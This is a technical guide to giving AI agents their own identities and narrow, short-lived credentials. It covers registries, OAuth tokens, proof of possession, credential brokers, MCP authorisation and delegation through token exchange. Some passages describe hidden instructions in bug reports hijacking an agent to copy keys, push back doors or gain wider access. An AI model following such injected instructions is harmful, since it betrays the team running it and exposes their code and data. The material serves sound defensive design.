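| Product | Every copy gets access to all three repositories | Show that a repair agent acted, but not whose | 1 |
| Deployment (one team's installation) | Each team's copies get access to that team's repository | Show which team's agent acted | 3 |
| Running instance | Can differ between copies | Show which copy acted | 12 at a time, about 4,400 a year |
| Task | Can match a single bug report | Show which bug the agent was working on | About 11,000 a year |

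One identity for the whole product is too broad, because a bug report that misleads one team's agent could lead to changes in another team's code. One identity per task means 11,000 a year, which is too many to review by hand. A team that chooses this option has to let software create and delete the identities, and review the rules in that software instead.

An identity per deployment suits the repair agent best. Alice's four copies do the same job and need the same rights, so separate permissions for each would add work without adding protection. She still needs to know which copy did what. *No AI Agent Without Identity* compares a running copy to a user's login session. One user can have several sessions open, but the log should still distinguish between them. The same post argues that a helper agent in a public chatbot and one on a developer's workstation should have different identities,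 even if they share a design, because their tools and risks differ.

Limits for individual tasks can go into the credentials instead. Spruce Systems (2026), in a comment to NIST, proposed combining a stable identity for auditing with permissions that last for one task or session. NIST had asked about fixed or changing data, and this proposal uses both while keeping the number of identities small.

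The Coalition for Secure AI appears to go further, recommending both an identity for every running instance and a "persistent identity" that lasts for the agent's whole life. A company can do both by registering the agent once and deriving a temporary identity for each instance from that record, as in the coalition's example of an invoice agent. This is worth the trouble when instances handle different customers' data, because the company can then give each instance access to only one customer's data and shut down one instance without stopping the others.

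SPIRE normally gives the same certificate and key to all processes on one machine that match the same entry, so a service cannot tell Alice's four copies apart by their certificates. The surrounding program can add an instance number to each request, but the service has to trust the program to report it correctly. If the team needs stronger evidence, it has to register each copy separately, with conditions that only that copy meets.

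One process can also contain several agents. Suppose Alice's team adds an agent that writes release notes and runs it inside the same program as the repair agent. Both agents now share a workload identity, so the release-notes agent can edit the repository. DataRobot considers plain workload identity sufficient only if each agent maps to one workload, a registry holds the authoritative record, and the identity lasts for the agent's whole life. Alice's simplest fix is to run the two agents as separate processes.

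The coalition also permits a "crew" of collaborating agents to share a service account with a group label. This is hard to reconcile with its own advice to eliminate shared accounts. If a crew member deletes a file, the company will need another record to identify which agent did it.

### An owner, a registry entry and a planned end

Somebody has to be responsible for each agent's identity, because it can still exist after everyone has forgotten why it was created. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners recommend treating each agent as a distinct identity with narrow rights, according to Enterprise Security Tech. Surace, a commentator quoted in the same article, says that "every agent should have a human owner" who approves what the agent may do and which risks it may take. *Identity security for AI agents* (Anthony, 2026), a report from a conference in October,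 says companies are moving in this direction. SailPoint, which sells identity software, ran the conference, so its speakers and guests may be ahead of most companies.

A team mailbox is a poor owner for an agent because each member can assume that another is reading it. A single person may leave or fall ill, so Alice's company can name her as owner and a colleague, Ben, as deputy. It can then block the agent if neither confirms every few months that the agent is still needed. The owner also needs the power to stop the agent, because naming Alice does little good if she has to ask another department and wait a week.

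The registry is the company's authoritative list of its agents. The Coalition for Secure AI wants it to contain each agent's identifiers, versions, state, owner and risk class, along with the runtime identities the agent may use. Alice could add the repair agent's purpose, its accounts at other services and a review date.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | `spiffe://example.com/agents/orders/repair-agent` |
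| Purpose | Fix reported bugs in the orders repository |
| Owner and deputy | Alice; Ben |
| Where it may run | `build-7`, as user `repair`, from the approved container image |
| Accounts elsewhere | Code host, issue tracker, staging database |
| Last reviewed versions | Program, model, prompt and list of tools |
| Risk class | High capability; staging contains only invented customers |
| State | Active; next review 1 March |

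The accounts field matters most when something goes wrong. Without it, a colleague trying to stop the agent at night may disable its workload identity but overlook its account at the code host.

Large organisations find it difficult even to list their AI agents. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing AI agents' identities, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

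The owner's name belongs in the registry, but it doesn't have to be part of the identifier. Atsign, quoted in the previous section, names each agent under the person or role it works for, so logs immediately show whose agent acted. But an identifier containing `alice` would reveal Alice's name to every outside service the agent uses, and it would be wrong once Ben took over. Naming the agent after the team avoids both problems.

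The privacy question also arises in standards work. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks why anyone wants to identify agents and what identifying them means for the people they act for. Flanagan wrote after the IETF's meeting in San Francisco, where identifying agents came up repeatedly. The OAuth and WIMSE groups met there, and an exploratory session covered how to trace what agents do under delegated authority. Such sessions usually come before a working group is formed, so a finished standard on that subject may be some way off.

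When Alice's team no longer needs the agent, it should remove the SPIRE entry first, because otherwise the helper will keep renewing the certificate. It can then close the accounts at the code host, the tracker and the database. The Coalition for Secure AI also requires companies to erase private keys and revoke any rights the agent has passed on to others. The registry entry should stay, marked as retired, so that old logs remain readable. The team should never give the name `repair-agent` to a new agent, because the new agent would inherit any permission that somebody forgot to delete.

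### When the agent changes but its name stays the same

Suppose Alice switches the repair agent to a newer model in January, rewrites its prompt in February and adds a web-search tool in March. The agent also keeps notes on past bugs and reads them before starting on a new one. By April it may behave quite differently, but it still has the same name and the same rights on every service.

If the agent got a new identity with every change, each name would refer to only one version of it. But the team would have to grant all the permissions again each time, people would soon approve them without looking, and the agent's history would be scattered over dozens of names. If the agent keeps a permanent name, rights that Ben approved after testing one model pass to another that nobody has tested. South (2025), the lead editor of a whitepaper on agent identity, presents identities centred on the agent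 itself as one of the field's complex long-term questions, along with how to distinguish AI workloads from other programs.

The Coalition for Secure AI keeps an agent's name stable and attaches versions to it. The agent's record can include its code hash, model version, tools, knowledge sources and settings. A company can then require a signed manifest, a file listing the approved model and its version, and check it when the agent runs. If the check fails, the company blocks high-impact actions and starts revoking the agent's access. The coalition means this to counter an attack in which somebody replaces the approved model and the replacement keeps using the agent's credentials.

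For the highest-risk agents, the coalition describes a hardware-based check. The agent's code runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot read. The environment generates a key pair and produces a signed statement that ties the key to a measurement of the loaded code. An attestation service verifies the statement and issues a short-lived identity document, which other services check before they grant access. If someone alters the code, the measurement changes and the attestation service does not issue the document. In September, Jadhav (2026) reported in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* that Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform also combines software controls with optional hardware monitoring.

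Attestation of this kind can show that particular code was loaded on particular hardware and that a key belongs to it, but not what the agent will do. When the repair agent reads a bug report with a hidden instruction, its code, model and settings don't change, so every measurement still matches. The agent's memory is even harder to attest because it changes with each task, so nobody can approve its contents in advance, and an outsider may be able to influence it by filing a bug.

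The measurement also doesn't cover a model on a provider's servers. Alice's container holds only the program that calls the model, so attesting the container cannot show which model answered. Unless the provider offers its own attestation, she has to rely on the model name in its response. If that name always points to the provider's latest version, the model can change without her team changing anything. She should request a fixed version where the provider offers one.

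The coalition's approach is still worth adopting, because it catches swapped software and gives investigators a record of which version acted. Alice's team can decide in advance which changes require a new review. A new model or tool does, but a corrected spelling mistake in the prompt probably doesn't. If the agent's purpose changes, it needs a new identity, because the old permissions were for a different job.

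### A check for the reviewer

A reviewer can start with the services and trace their accounts back to the agent, because even a tidy registry may omit the accounts that matter.

1. Pick one recent change at the code host and one query in the staging database's log. Each should carry the agent's own name. Find the registry entry for that name and call the owner, who should be able to explain what the agent does and how to stop it.
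2. List every non-human account at both services and look for each in the registry. An account without an entry may belong to an agent that nobody is watching.
3. Request the agent's identity document from a different user account on `build-7`, then through the agent's own shell tool. Both requests should fail.
4. Start a copy of the agent from a slightly altered container image. It should receive no identity document.
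5. Compare the model, prompt and tools now in use with the versions in the registry. Any difference should have a dated approval.
6. Suspend the agent's identity and its accounts for two hours, which is longer than a certificate lasts by default. After any certificate already issued has expired, the agent should be unable to log in anywhere, while Alice carries on working. If her access stops too, they still share a credential.

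## Issuing narrow, short-lived credentials

The repair agent now has its own account at the code host, and Alice's team has to decide how the agent will log in. The quickest choice is a static API key, a long random string that the code host accepts until somebody deletes it. The log would then show the agent's name, but anyone who copied the key could use it too, often to do everything the account can do. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) urges companies to treat API keys as "deprecated technology". The Coalition for Secure AI tolerates them, along with long-lived service accounts, in simple, low-risk cases.

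Most of the alternatives come from OAuth, a family of standards under which a token server issues access tokens with limits attached. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft with contributors from AWS, OpenAI and Okta, among others, applies these standards to agents and defines no new protocol. Alice's team can start from the static key and tighten one property at a time.

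### Expiry

If a team replaces a static key every 90 days, a thief who copies it at a random moment can use it for 45 days on average. With a token that expires after 15 minutes, that average falls to seven and a half minutes.

The OpenID Foundation recommends that most agent tokens expire within minutes. Its members have seen companies store tokens that last four months for agents to use, which in practice makes them permanent keys. However, an agent that runs around the clock on 15-minute tokens needs 96 of them a day, and a token server outage stops it even sooner than a SPIRE outage would.

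Expiry does little against fast damage. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and a 15-minute token lasts a hundred times as long. Expiry also does little against a continuing leak, because a thief who can read the log where the agent writes its tokens can always get a current one. Many OAuth programs also store a refresh token, which they exchange for new access tokens. If a 90-day refresh token is kept next to the 15-minute token, a thief who takes it can keep getting new access tokens for up to 90 days.

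### Audience

A token's audience is the service meant to accept it. An attacker who takes over the issue tracker can collect the tokens the agent sends there with every request and try them at the code host. If each token includes its audience and the code host checks it, the attempt fails.

The attacker can still use the tokens at the tracker itself. The protection also depends on every service making the check. A service that skips it works normally with the right tokens, so nobody notices the fault until somebody tries a wrong one.

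### Scope, and limits that a scope cannot express

A scope is the stated limit on what a credential permits, usually a short label such as `repo:write`. Suppose the code host has 20 kinds of permission and Alice's company keeps 30 repositories there. A full-access scope gives the agent 600 combinations of permission and repository. The agent needs three, all in the orders repository: reading code, pushing a branch and opening a pull request. The other 597 include merging changes and deleting repositories.

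A 15-minute token with three permissions thus gives a thief 1/200 of the combinations for 1/8,640 of the time. The product is about 1 in 1.7 million, but it measures risk poorly because some permissions allow much more harm than others. One of the three remaining permissions is pushing code, which is what a saboteur would want.

Ordinary scopes are also a clumsy way to name one repository. A label such as `repo:write` often covers every repository the account can open. The code host could define a label for each repository, but the list would keep growing, and labels cope badly with limits such as a sum of money. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, replace the label with structured data in a field called `authorization_details`. Alice's program could request this:

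```json
[
  {
    "type": "https://code.example/repository",
    "identifier": "orders",
    "actions": ["read_code", "push_branch", "open_pull_request"]
  }
]
```

The code host defines which fields and values each `type` allows. The `identifier` limits the request to one repository. The token server must refuse any type or field it does not recognise, so that a misspelt limit produces an error instead of a token with broader access.

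Each object permits every action it lists on every kind of data it lists. If Alice lists code and issues as the data and reading and writing as the actions, the agent may write to both. To let it write code but only read issues, she needs a separate object for each.

Because each service defines its own types, there is no standard way to compare two requests. To confirm that a new request is narrower than an earlier one, a token server needs rules for that service. Programs also lack a standard way to find out which types a service offers. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes one, along with an error message that identifies what a program's token lacks.

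Some services offer similar limits without this standard. A GitHub App, an application with its own identity on the code host, can request a token limited to named repositories and permissions. The token expires after an hour and can never exceed the app's own permissions. If the request omits the list of permissions, the token gets all of the app's permissions, so Alice's team should restrict the app as well as each token.

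### Proof of possession

Even with all these limits, the token is still a bearer token. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes how to tie it to a private key that only the legitimate sender holds.

1. The agent's program generates a private key and a matching public key. When it requests a token, it attaches a proof, a short signed message that contains the public key.
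2. The token server binds the token to that key, for example by putting a hash of the public key into the token.
3. For each request to the code host, the program signs a new proof. This contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
4. The code host checks the signature, confirms that the key matches the one bound to the token, and compares the proof with the request it received. It refuses old proofs and can also refuse an identifier it has seen before.

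A thief who finds the token in a log cannot sign a proof. A captured proof fails at any other address, and at the same address it should work for only seconds or minutes. Signed proofs and audience limits are both meant to stop attackers from replaying tokens at other services. Fett and colleagues consider proofs more robust, and many companies found audience limits too cumbersome, but Alice's team can use both.

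DPoP stops protecting the agent if an attacker can run code where the key is. Suppose a hidden instruction in a bug report makes the agent run a command in the same container as the key. The command could copy a key file. If the key is in a security chip, the command can't copy it but may still be able to make the chip sign requests. It could even sign proofs with future dates and send them to the attacker for later use, unless the service requires each proof to include an unpredictable value from the service. As with the SPIRE certificate, running shell commands in a second container keeps them away from the key.

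The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request. If one address accepts every database query, a proof for that address does not show which query the agent meant to send. The encrypted connection has to protect the body instead.

### The repair agent's token

With all four properties, the agent's token for the code host could contain these fields.

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | `https://login.code.example` | Names the token server that signed the token |
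| `sub` | `repair-agent` | Names the agent's account, so that the log does too |
| `aud` | `https://code.example` | Lets other services refuse the token |
| `iat`, `exp` | 14:00, 14:15 | Give the time of issue and of expiry |
| `authorization_details` | `orders`: read code, push a branch, open a pull request | Limits the token to three permissions in one repository |
| `cnf` | Hash of the agent's public key | Ties the token to the private key |
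| `jti` | A unique identifier | Lets an investigator trace one token through the logs |

The tracker and the staging database each need a separate credential. A single token for all three services would have three audiences, so a break-in at any one would expose the other two.

### Keeping the credential away from the agent

A credential broker is a component outside the agent that holds a credential and attaches it to approved requests. Because the agent never holds the credential, the credential cannot end up in the agent's logs or the model's text. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker that works roughly as follows.

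1. The agent's tool asks the broker to make a request. It names the credential it needs but does not have the secret.
2. The broker asks the operating system which process is calling.
3. It checks the method, host and path against the permitted ones, and refuses a request that already carries a credential of the caller's own.
4. It checks the size and structure of the body.
5. It attaches the real credential, sends the request, removes any secrets from the response and returns the rest.

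The broker has to check each request before attaching a key, because a proxy that added a key to whatever the agent sent could send the key to an attacker's server. For SSH, Jin and colleagues' broker runs the command itself instead of giving the agent access to an unlocked key.

Companies already run brokers. Anthropic stores OAuth tokens for custom tools in a vault, and a proxy fetches them when the agent calls a tool. Its agents can also push and pull code without handling the token. In Docker's sandboxes, the agent has only a placeholder, `proxy-managed`, and a proxy on the host machine inserts the real value, but only for encrypted requests. Docker's *Manage credentials* documents a `passthrough` setting that sends the real token into the sandbox, so a reviewer should look for it.

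A shell tool may be able to reach a service without going through the broker. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a gateway with a built-in broker, ranks three remedies. The weakest is to scan the agent's settings for built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's. A stronger one is to block every network route except the one to the gateway. The strongest is to keep all secrets in the broker, so a tool that bypasses the gateway has no secrets to use. But some services, such as the internal dashboard in Alice's inventory, require no credential, so her team needs the network block too.

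A hijacked agent can still misuse the connections it is allowed to use. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a health-care system with a broker beside each agent. An attacker who takes over an agent in that system can reach the broker's interface but not the keys. At Alice's company, such an attacker could push a back door to the orders repository and open a pull request with a harmless title. Every check would pass, because the request has the right form and comes from the right program. This is the confused deputy problem again, and *AI Identity* (2026) points out that OAuth does not prevent it either.

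The broker still helps after a hijacking, because the team can close the connection and the attacker has no key to use elsewhere. But the broker also gathers many credentials in one place. Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker does not have full control of the broker's machine, so the agent should have no administrator rights there.

### Authorisation in MCP

The latest version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), from July 2026, uses several of these properties for remote servers. It describes this sequence for when a client has no token.

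1. The client calls the MCP server without a token. The server refuses and returns the address of a document about itself, ideally with the scopes that the call needs.
2. The client reads in the document which token server to use, and identifies itself there.
3. The client opens a browser so that a person can approve the access. Its request must include a `resource` parameter, which contains the MCP server's address and tells the token server which audience the token is for.
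4. The token server returns a one-time code. The client exchanges it for a token and proves, with a secret it made in advance, that it started the process.
5. The client attaches the token to every request, and the MCP server checks that it is the intended audience.

An agent that works at night has nobody at the browser for step 3. The specification also allows clients to act on their own behalf with their own credentials. Under another July change, a client must store these credentials with the name of the token server that issued them and never use them at a different one. Without this rule, a malicious MCP server could direct the client to a token server that collects its credentials. Model Context Protocol also requires the client to register again if the token server changes.

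The `resource` parameter only works if the token server supports it, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*. MCP also sends the resulting token as an ordinary bearer token. Ambekar (2026), in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession*, proposes a way to add proof of possession to MCP, but this is an individual's draft and not part of the protocol.

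An MCP server often stands in front of another service. The tracker's MCP server, for example, may have to call the tracker's own programming interface. Forwarding the agent's token, a practice called token passthrough, would be simplest, but it breaks MCP's rule against passing tokens on. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for the rule:

- One service has to accept a token meant for the other, which defeats the audience check.
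- The agent could take the token straight to the tracker and avoid any rate limits or checks in the MCP server.
- The tracker's log may attribute a request to the wrong source, since the token does not identify the MCP server that sent it.
- A thief with a stolen token could use the MCP server as a route for extracting data.

The MCP server has to obtain a separate token for the tracker. This token gives the server authority of its own, as the compiler had in Hardy's story, so the server must check what each caller may do before using it. Token exchange, covered in the next section, can keep the tracker token linked to the caller.

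### How MCP servers authenticate in practice

Many MCP servers have no authentication. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,973 live servers found through two search engines for internet-connected systems. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools, 29.00% relied on a static token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled at random were tests or demonstrations, but one that its owner had meant for internal use gave access to more than 5,000 internal records with customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

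Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. They chose servers that let unknown clients register automatically, so the sample was not random, and flaws in that registration affected 96.6% of the servers. The July version of MCP deprecates this form of registration but keeps it for compatibility with older systems.

*Exposed by Design*, an August 2026 audit, found even less use of OAuth, with 380 of 414 servers (91.8%) lacking it. Some static tokens were empty or easy to guess. The auditors tested servers by interacting with them, which probably over-represented open ones, so Zhou and colleagues' larger count is probably the better guide to overall shares. Across a wider pool of 640 servers, the audit counted 687 tools that offered shell command execution without authentication. Both studies covered only servers reachable from the internet,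 and those inside company networks may be more or less secure.

Before connecting the repair agent to a remote server, Alice can call one of the server's harmless tools without a token. If the call works, anyone else who can reach the server can make it too.

### When a service offers only broad permissions

If the issue tracker offers only full-access keys, Alice's team should first check whether it can restrict the account behind the key, since a full-access key to a read-only account can still only read. Databases usually allow this, so the team can give the agent a read-only staging account.

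If the account has no such setting, a broker can limit what the key is used for by allowing only requests that read issues. The key itself still permits everything, so this works only as long as the key stays in the broker. It is harder with services that accept reads and writes at the same address, because the broker has to parse the body of each request to tell them apart. If nobody can write a reliable rule, the team could have an ordinary program copy new issues to a place the agent can read, and give the agent no tracker credential.

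The model provider's key is a common example of the problem. In March 2026 the OpenID Foundation noted that most model providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required API keys for direct access. Some companies therefore run a gateway just to keep the key away from the agent. Alice's team could also put this key in the broker and set a spending limit on it.

### When the agent needs more access than planned

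Sometimes the repair agent will trace a bug to a shared library in another repository. If Alice gives it access to all 30 repositories in case this happens, she loses the benefit of a narrow token. MCP's alternative is step-up authorisation, in which the server refuses the call and lists the missing scopes, and the client requests a new token that adds them to its existing scopes. The Agentic AI Foundation connects this part of the July version to long tasks whose needs become clear only as new information arrives.

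Keeping the old scopes prevents the client from losing access halfway through a task, but each addition gives the token more permissions. After a week of varied bugs, the agent could hold nearly every permission it has ever needed. Alice's program should therefore start work on each bug with only the original three permissions and discard any additions when the bug is closed.

Someone also has to decide whether to approve the extra access. If the token server approves every request, an agent following a hidden instruction in a bug report can get more access as easily as one that needs it for its task. If the server asks Alice each time, she may fall back into the habit of approving everything, which NIST calls consent fatigue. The team can instead set limits in advance. For example, the token server could allow the agent to read the shared library automatically, ask Alice before allowing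 a write to it, and always refuse access to production. MCP also lets a client that acts on its own behalf give up when it lacks a scope, so the agent could report the problem and move on to the next bug.

A badly designed server can lead a client to request broader access than it needs. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), if the server does not name the scopes a call needs, the client is meant to request every scope on the server's published list. MCP's guidance therefore warns developers against listing every possible scope there and against using catch-all scopes such as `full-access`.

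### The first secret

A program needs some credential to obtain its first short-lived token. A GitHub App token lasts an hour, but the app requests it with a private key, which GitHub tells users to store in the repository's secrets when they set up automated workflows. Anyone who copies that key can keep requesting new tokens until the owner revokes the key, so the one-hour limit protects only against theft of the token.

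A workload identity can replace the stored secret if the service accepts that identity. *AI Identity* describes how a program with a SPIFFE identity can exchange it for a token from Vault, HashiCorp's software for storing secrets, and then retrieve the secrets it needs. The team then relies on Vault's rules about which program may read which secret. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP01 Implement strong authentication for agent identities* recommends strict rules of this kind so that one agent cannot retrieve another's tokens.

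If a service requires a long-lived key, Alice's team can keep the key in the broker, or in hardware that signs requests without releasing the key. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes that agents normally log in with hardware-held keys, using a separate credential for each service, much as people do with passkeys. The proposal is a design for a future standard, so Alice cannot expect her code host to support it yet.

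### Testing the credentials

A reviewer can ask for a test token with exactly the repair agent's settings and try to misuse it.

1. Use the token 16 minutes after it was issued. The code host should refuse it.
2. Send a fresh token to the tracker, which should refuse it as meant for another service.
3. Use a fresh token to read a second repository and to merge a pull request in the first. Both attempts should fail.
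4. Copy a fresh token to another computer without its private key. The code host should refuse it there. If it accepts the token, the team should record that this is a bearer token and keep its lifetime as short as the service allows.
5. Repeat the inventory's searches from the agent's shell tool, and search recent logs as well. Only placeholders should turn up.
6. Ask the broker to send a permitted request to an unapproved host, then to an unapproved path on an approved host. It should refuse both without attaching the credential.
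7. List every credential that can obtain another one, including refresh tokens and private keys. For each, the team should be able to say where it is, which programs can use it and how to replace it today.

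## Passing a person's authority to an agent and onward

The token that the repair agent now uses at the code host names only the agent. That is enough as long as everyone who can give the agent work has all the rights the agent has. But suppose Chloe, an intern, isn't allowed to read the staging database. The database can stop her from using the agent as a confused deputy only if the agent's requests also identify the person it is working for.

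### What the service sees

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways to pass on a person's authority. In impersonation, the agent receives a token that identifies the person, and the service cannot tell the agent from the person. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token identifies both. The `sub` (subject) field identifies the party whose authority the token carries, and the `act` (actor) field identifies whoever is using it.

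| Arrangement | Names in the token | What the code host can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts for itself | `sub`: `repair-agent` | The agent made the request |
| Impersonation | `sub`: `alice` | Alice made the request |
| Delegation | `sub`: `alice`; `act`: `repair-agent` | The agent made the request for Alice |

Jones and colleagues allow an impersonation token to be limited in scope and lifetime, or even to a single use, so it may contain the damage as well as a delegated token would. But the log will wrongly show that the person, rather than the agent, acted. Members of the OpenID Foundation's working group report that insurance companies have agents deciding claims while logged in as human adjusters. If a customer disputes a refusal, the log will list an adjuster who may never have seen the claim.

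The Coalition for Secure AI prefers delegation for anything beyond simple, tool-like operations. It also wants every agent to have its own baseline rights, separate from those of anyone it acts for.

### The overlap rule

Once both parties are named, the system still has to decide what the agent may do. A safe rule is to allow an action only if Alice may do it, the agent may do it and the task needs it. The effective authority is then *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*, where *U* is the user's rights, *A* the agent's rights and *T* the task's needs. The rule applies as follows to the bug in which exports fail for orders with no items.

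| Action | Alice may | Agent may | Task needs it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a branch to the orders repository | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read item counts in staging | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read customers' addresses in staging | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Merge a pull request | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Restart a production service | Yes | No | No | Refused |

If Chloe asks for the same fix, the second row changes to a refusal because she isn't allowed to read staging. The agent can still try to find the bug from the code alone, or ask somebody with access to take over.

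*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) applies the first two parts of the rule to agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines. A gateway exchanges the user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent, and each tool server allows only actions that both are permitted to take. The design is sensible, but the paper reports no measurements of how well it stops attacks.

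The same paper describes a second method for Kubernetes itself. The agent adds a header naming the user, and Kubernetes checks that user's permissions and logs both identities. This prevents Chloe from reading data she isn't allowed to see. However, that check doesn't cover the agent's own limits, so an agent working for Alice could do anything she can in the cluster unless another rule stops it.

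The task's needs are the hardest part to write down, because the agent often discovers them only after reading the code. Alice's team could define one profile for ordinary bug fixes and another for bugs that involve customer records. Ordinary code or a person should choose the profile, because a hidden instruction in the bug report can influence the model's choice.

### Token exchange, step by step

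Suppose one token server issues tokens to both Alice and the agent. The agent can then obtain a delegated token for the code host in this way.

1. Alice logs in and asks for the fix. The program around the model receives a token that identifies her. Its only audience is the token server.
2. The program asks the token server for an exchange. It puts Alice's token in the field `subject_token` and the agent's own token in `actor_token`, with a type for each. It also names the code host as the `audience` and lists the `scope` it wants.
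3. The program authenticates itself to the token server. The standard leaves this choice to the operator, but warns that without it, anyone who steals a token can trade it for others.
4. The token server validates both tokens and applies its policy. Alice's token may contain a `may_act` field, which names a party that is allowed to act for her.
5. The token server returns a new token. If it granted a different scope from the one requested, it must include the granted scope in the response.
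6. The agent presents the new token to the code host, which checks it and applies the rules for Alice and for the repair agent.

Omitting the optional `actor_token` field can turn this into impersonation, because an exchange without it cannot produce a delegated token. Even when the field is included, the token server controls whether the resulting token contains both names. A developer who sends the right request but never decodes the returned token may expect the log to show the agent when it will show only Alice.

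Requesting access to several services at once is also risky, because Jones and colleagues define such a request as asking for every listed scope at every listed service. If the agent asks for `read` and `write` at the code host and the tracker, it is asking for four permissions, including write access to the tracker, which it doesn't need.

A token exchange normally leaves the original token valid and creates no lasting link between it and the new one. If Alice's company disables her login at 14:05, a token issued in her name at 14:00 may therefore keep working until it expires.

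### Adding a second agent

Alice's team adds a review agent to read and comment on each proposed change before a colleague does. The repair agent calls the review agent and passes along its token, whose audience is the review agent's address. The review agent exchanges that token for one it can use at the code host.

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.code.example",
  "aud": "https://code.example",
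  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "orders:read orders:comment",
  "act": {
    "sub": "review-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "repair-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` contains the current actor, and earlier actors are nested inside it, with the oldest deepest. So the review agent is now acting for Alice, and the repair agent acted for her earlier.

Under the standard, the code host may consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request. Earlier actors are "informational only". The code host may therefore refuse the review agent something it would allow the repair agent, but it must not refuse a request because `repair-agent` appears in the inner field. If Alice's team wants a rule about earlier actors, the token server must apply it before issuing the token.

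The inner field is also an incomplete history. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* that it records who acted but not which limits applied at each hop, and that only the token server writes it. The repair agent therefore leaves no evidence of its own that it passed the work on. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) write in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard doesn't define how to preserve and validate the path over successive exchanges. So the code host can't assume that a token lists every earlier actor.

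The `sub` field causes a more practical problem. If the review agent approves a change and the code host counts approvals by subject, the host will record that Alice approved a change made for her. The token above therefore permits comments but nothing that counts as an approval.

### Making authority shrink at each hop

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that the scope of a delegation chain narrow at each hop and never exceed what the delegating party may do. It also recommends limiting the chain's depth and invalidating everything downstream when somebody revokes a delegation. Token exchange allows narrowing but leaves it to the token server's policy, and every hop requires another call to that server.

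#### Tokens that the holder can restrict

Macaroons, which Google researchers and others introduced in 2014, let whoever holds a token add limits without contacting a server. They rely on HMAC, a function that computes a fingerprint of a message from a secret key. Nobody can feasibly recover the key from the fingerprint. The code host has a root key *K* and creates a token with the identifier *id*. Each new limit *c* uses the previous fingerprint as its key:

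*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*)  
*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁)  
*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *c*₂)

Suppose *c*₁ is "only the orders repository" and the repair agent adds *c*₂, "only read and comment". The repair agent gives the review agent the identifier, both limits and *s*₂. The review agent can add a third limit, but it can't remove the second, because that would require *s*₁, which it can't compute from *s*₂. The code host recomputes the series from *K* and checks that the result matches the value it received and that the request meets every limit.

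A service needs the shared key *K* to check a macaroon, and anything with *K* can also create new ones. Biscuit, a later design, uses public-key signatures instead, so a service can verify a token without being able to issue one. It expresses a token's limits in a small logic language.

Both designs suit an agent that hands out many small jobs quickly. *Identity Continuation Assertion* (2026), an individual's draft, describes this kind of offline restriction as appropriate within one trust domain when the user's identifier stays the same. But the agent chooses whether to apply the restriction, so a hijacked repair agent can still give its broader token to the review agent or to an attacker. The tokens also don't show who added a limit unless the designers add signatures for that purpose, and revoking a token requires a separate system.

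#### Transaction Tokens

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) covers calls between programs inside one organisation. When a request arrives from outside, the service that receives it exchanges the caller's access token for a transaction token, which typically lasts minutes or less. The new token contains the identity of the user or program, the purpose of the request, and facts about the request that should not change. The programs that handle the request pass the same token along, and each can check its signature.

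If Alice asks for a fix to bug 4127, the request's Transaction Token could contain that number. A compromised program further along can't change it to 9000 without invalidating the signature, so a service that releases test data for one bug at a time can refuse to release the data for bug 9000. NIST presents Transaction Tokens as a way to help reduce authority as it passes along a chain. In the basic flow, though, authority shrinks only once, when the request enters the system. Later programs receive the same token, so giving it a narrow purpose at the start matters more than the number of hops.

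In *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, Raut (2026) proposes token fields that identify the agent performing an action and the person or system that started it. Without an extension like this, a transaction token may identify a person but not the agent acting for them.

#### The Identity Assertion grant

When another company runs the issue tracker, that company has no reason to accept tokens from the token server at Alice's company. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) relies on the connection many companies already have through single sign-on, which lets staff log in to outside services through their employer's identity provider.

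1. Alice logs in through her company's identity provider, and the agent's application receives a signed statement of who she is.
2. The application exchanges the statement at the identity provider for a grant addressed to the tracker's token server.
3. It presents the grant there. The tracker's token server verifies it, decides how much access to allow and issues its own access token.
4. The application uses that token at the tracker.

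The identity team at Alice's company decides which applications may connect, so Alice doesn't see a consent screen from the tracker. The tracker can narrow or refuse the request. This arrangement lets the company see connections that staff would otherwise set up one by one. It also makes the identity team responsible for a decision that Alice may not know about.

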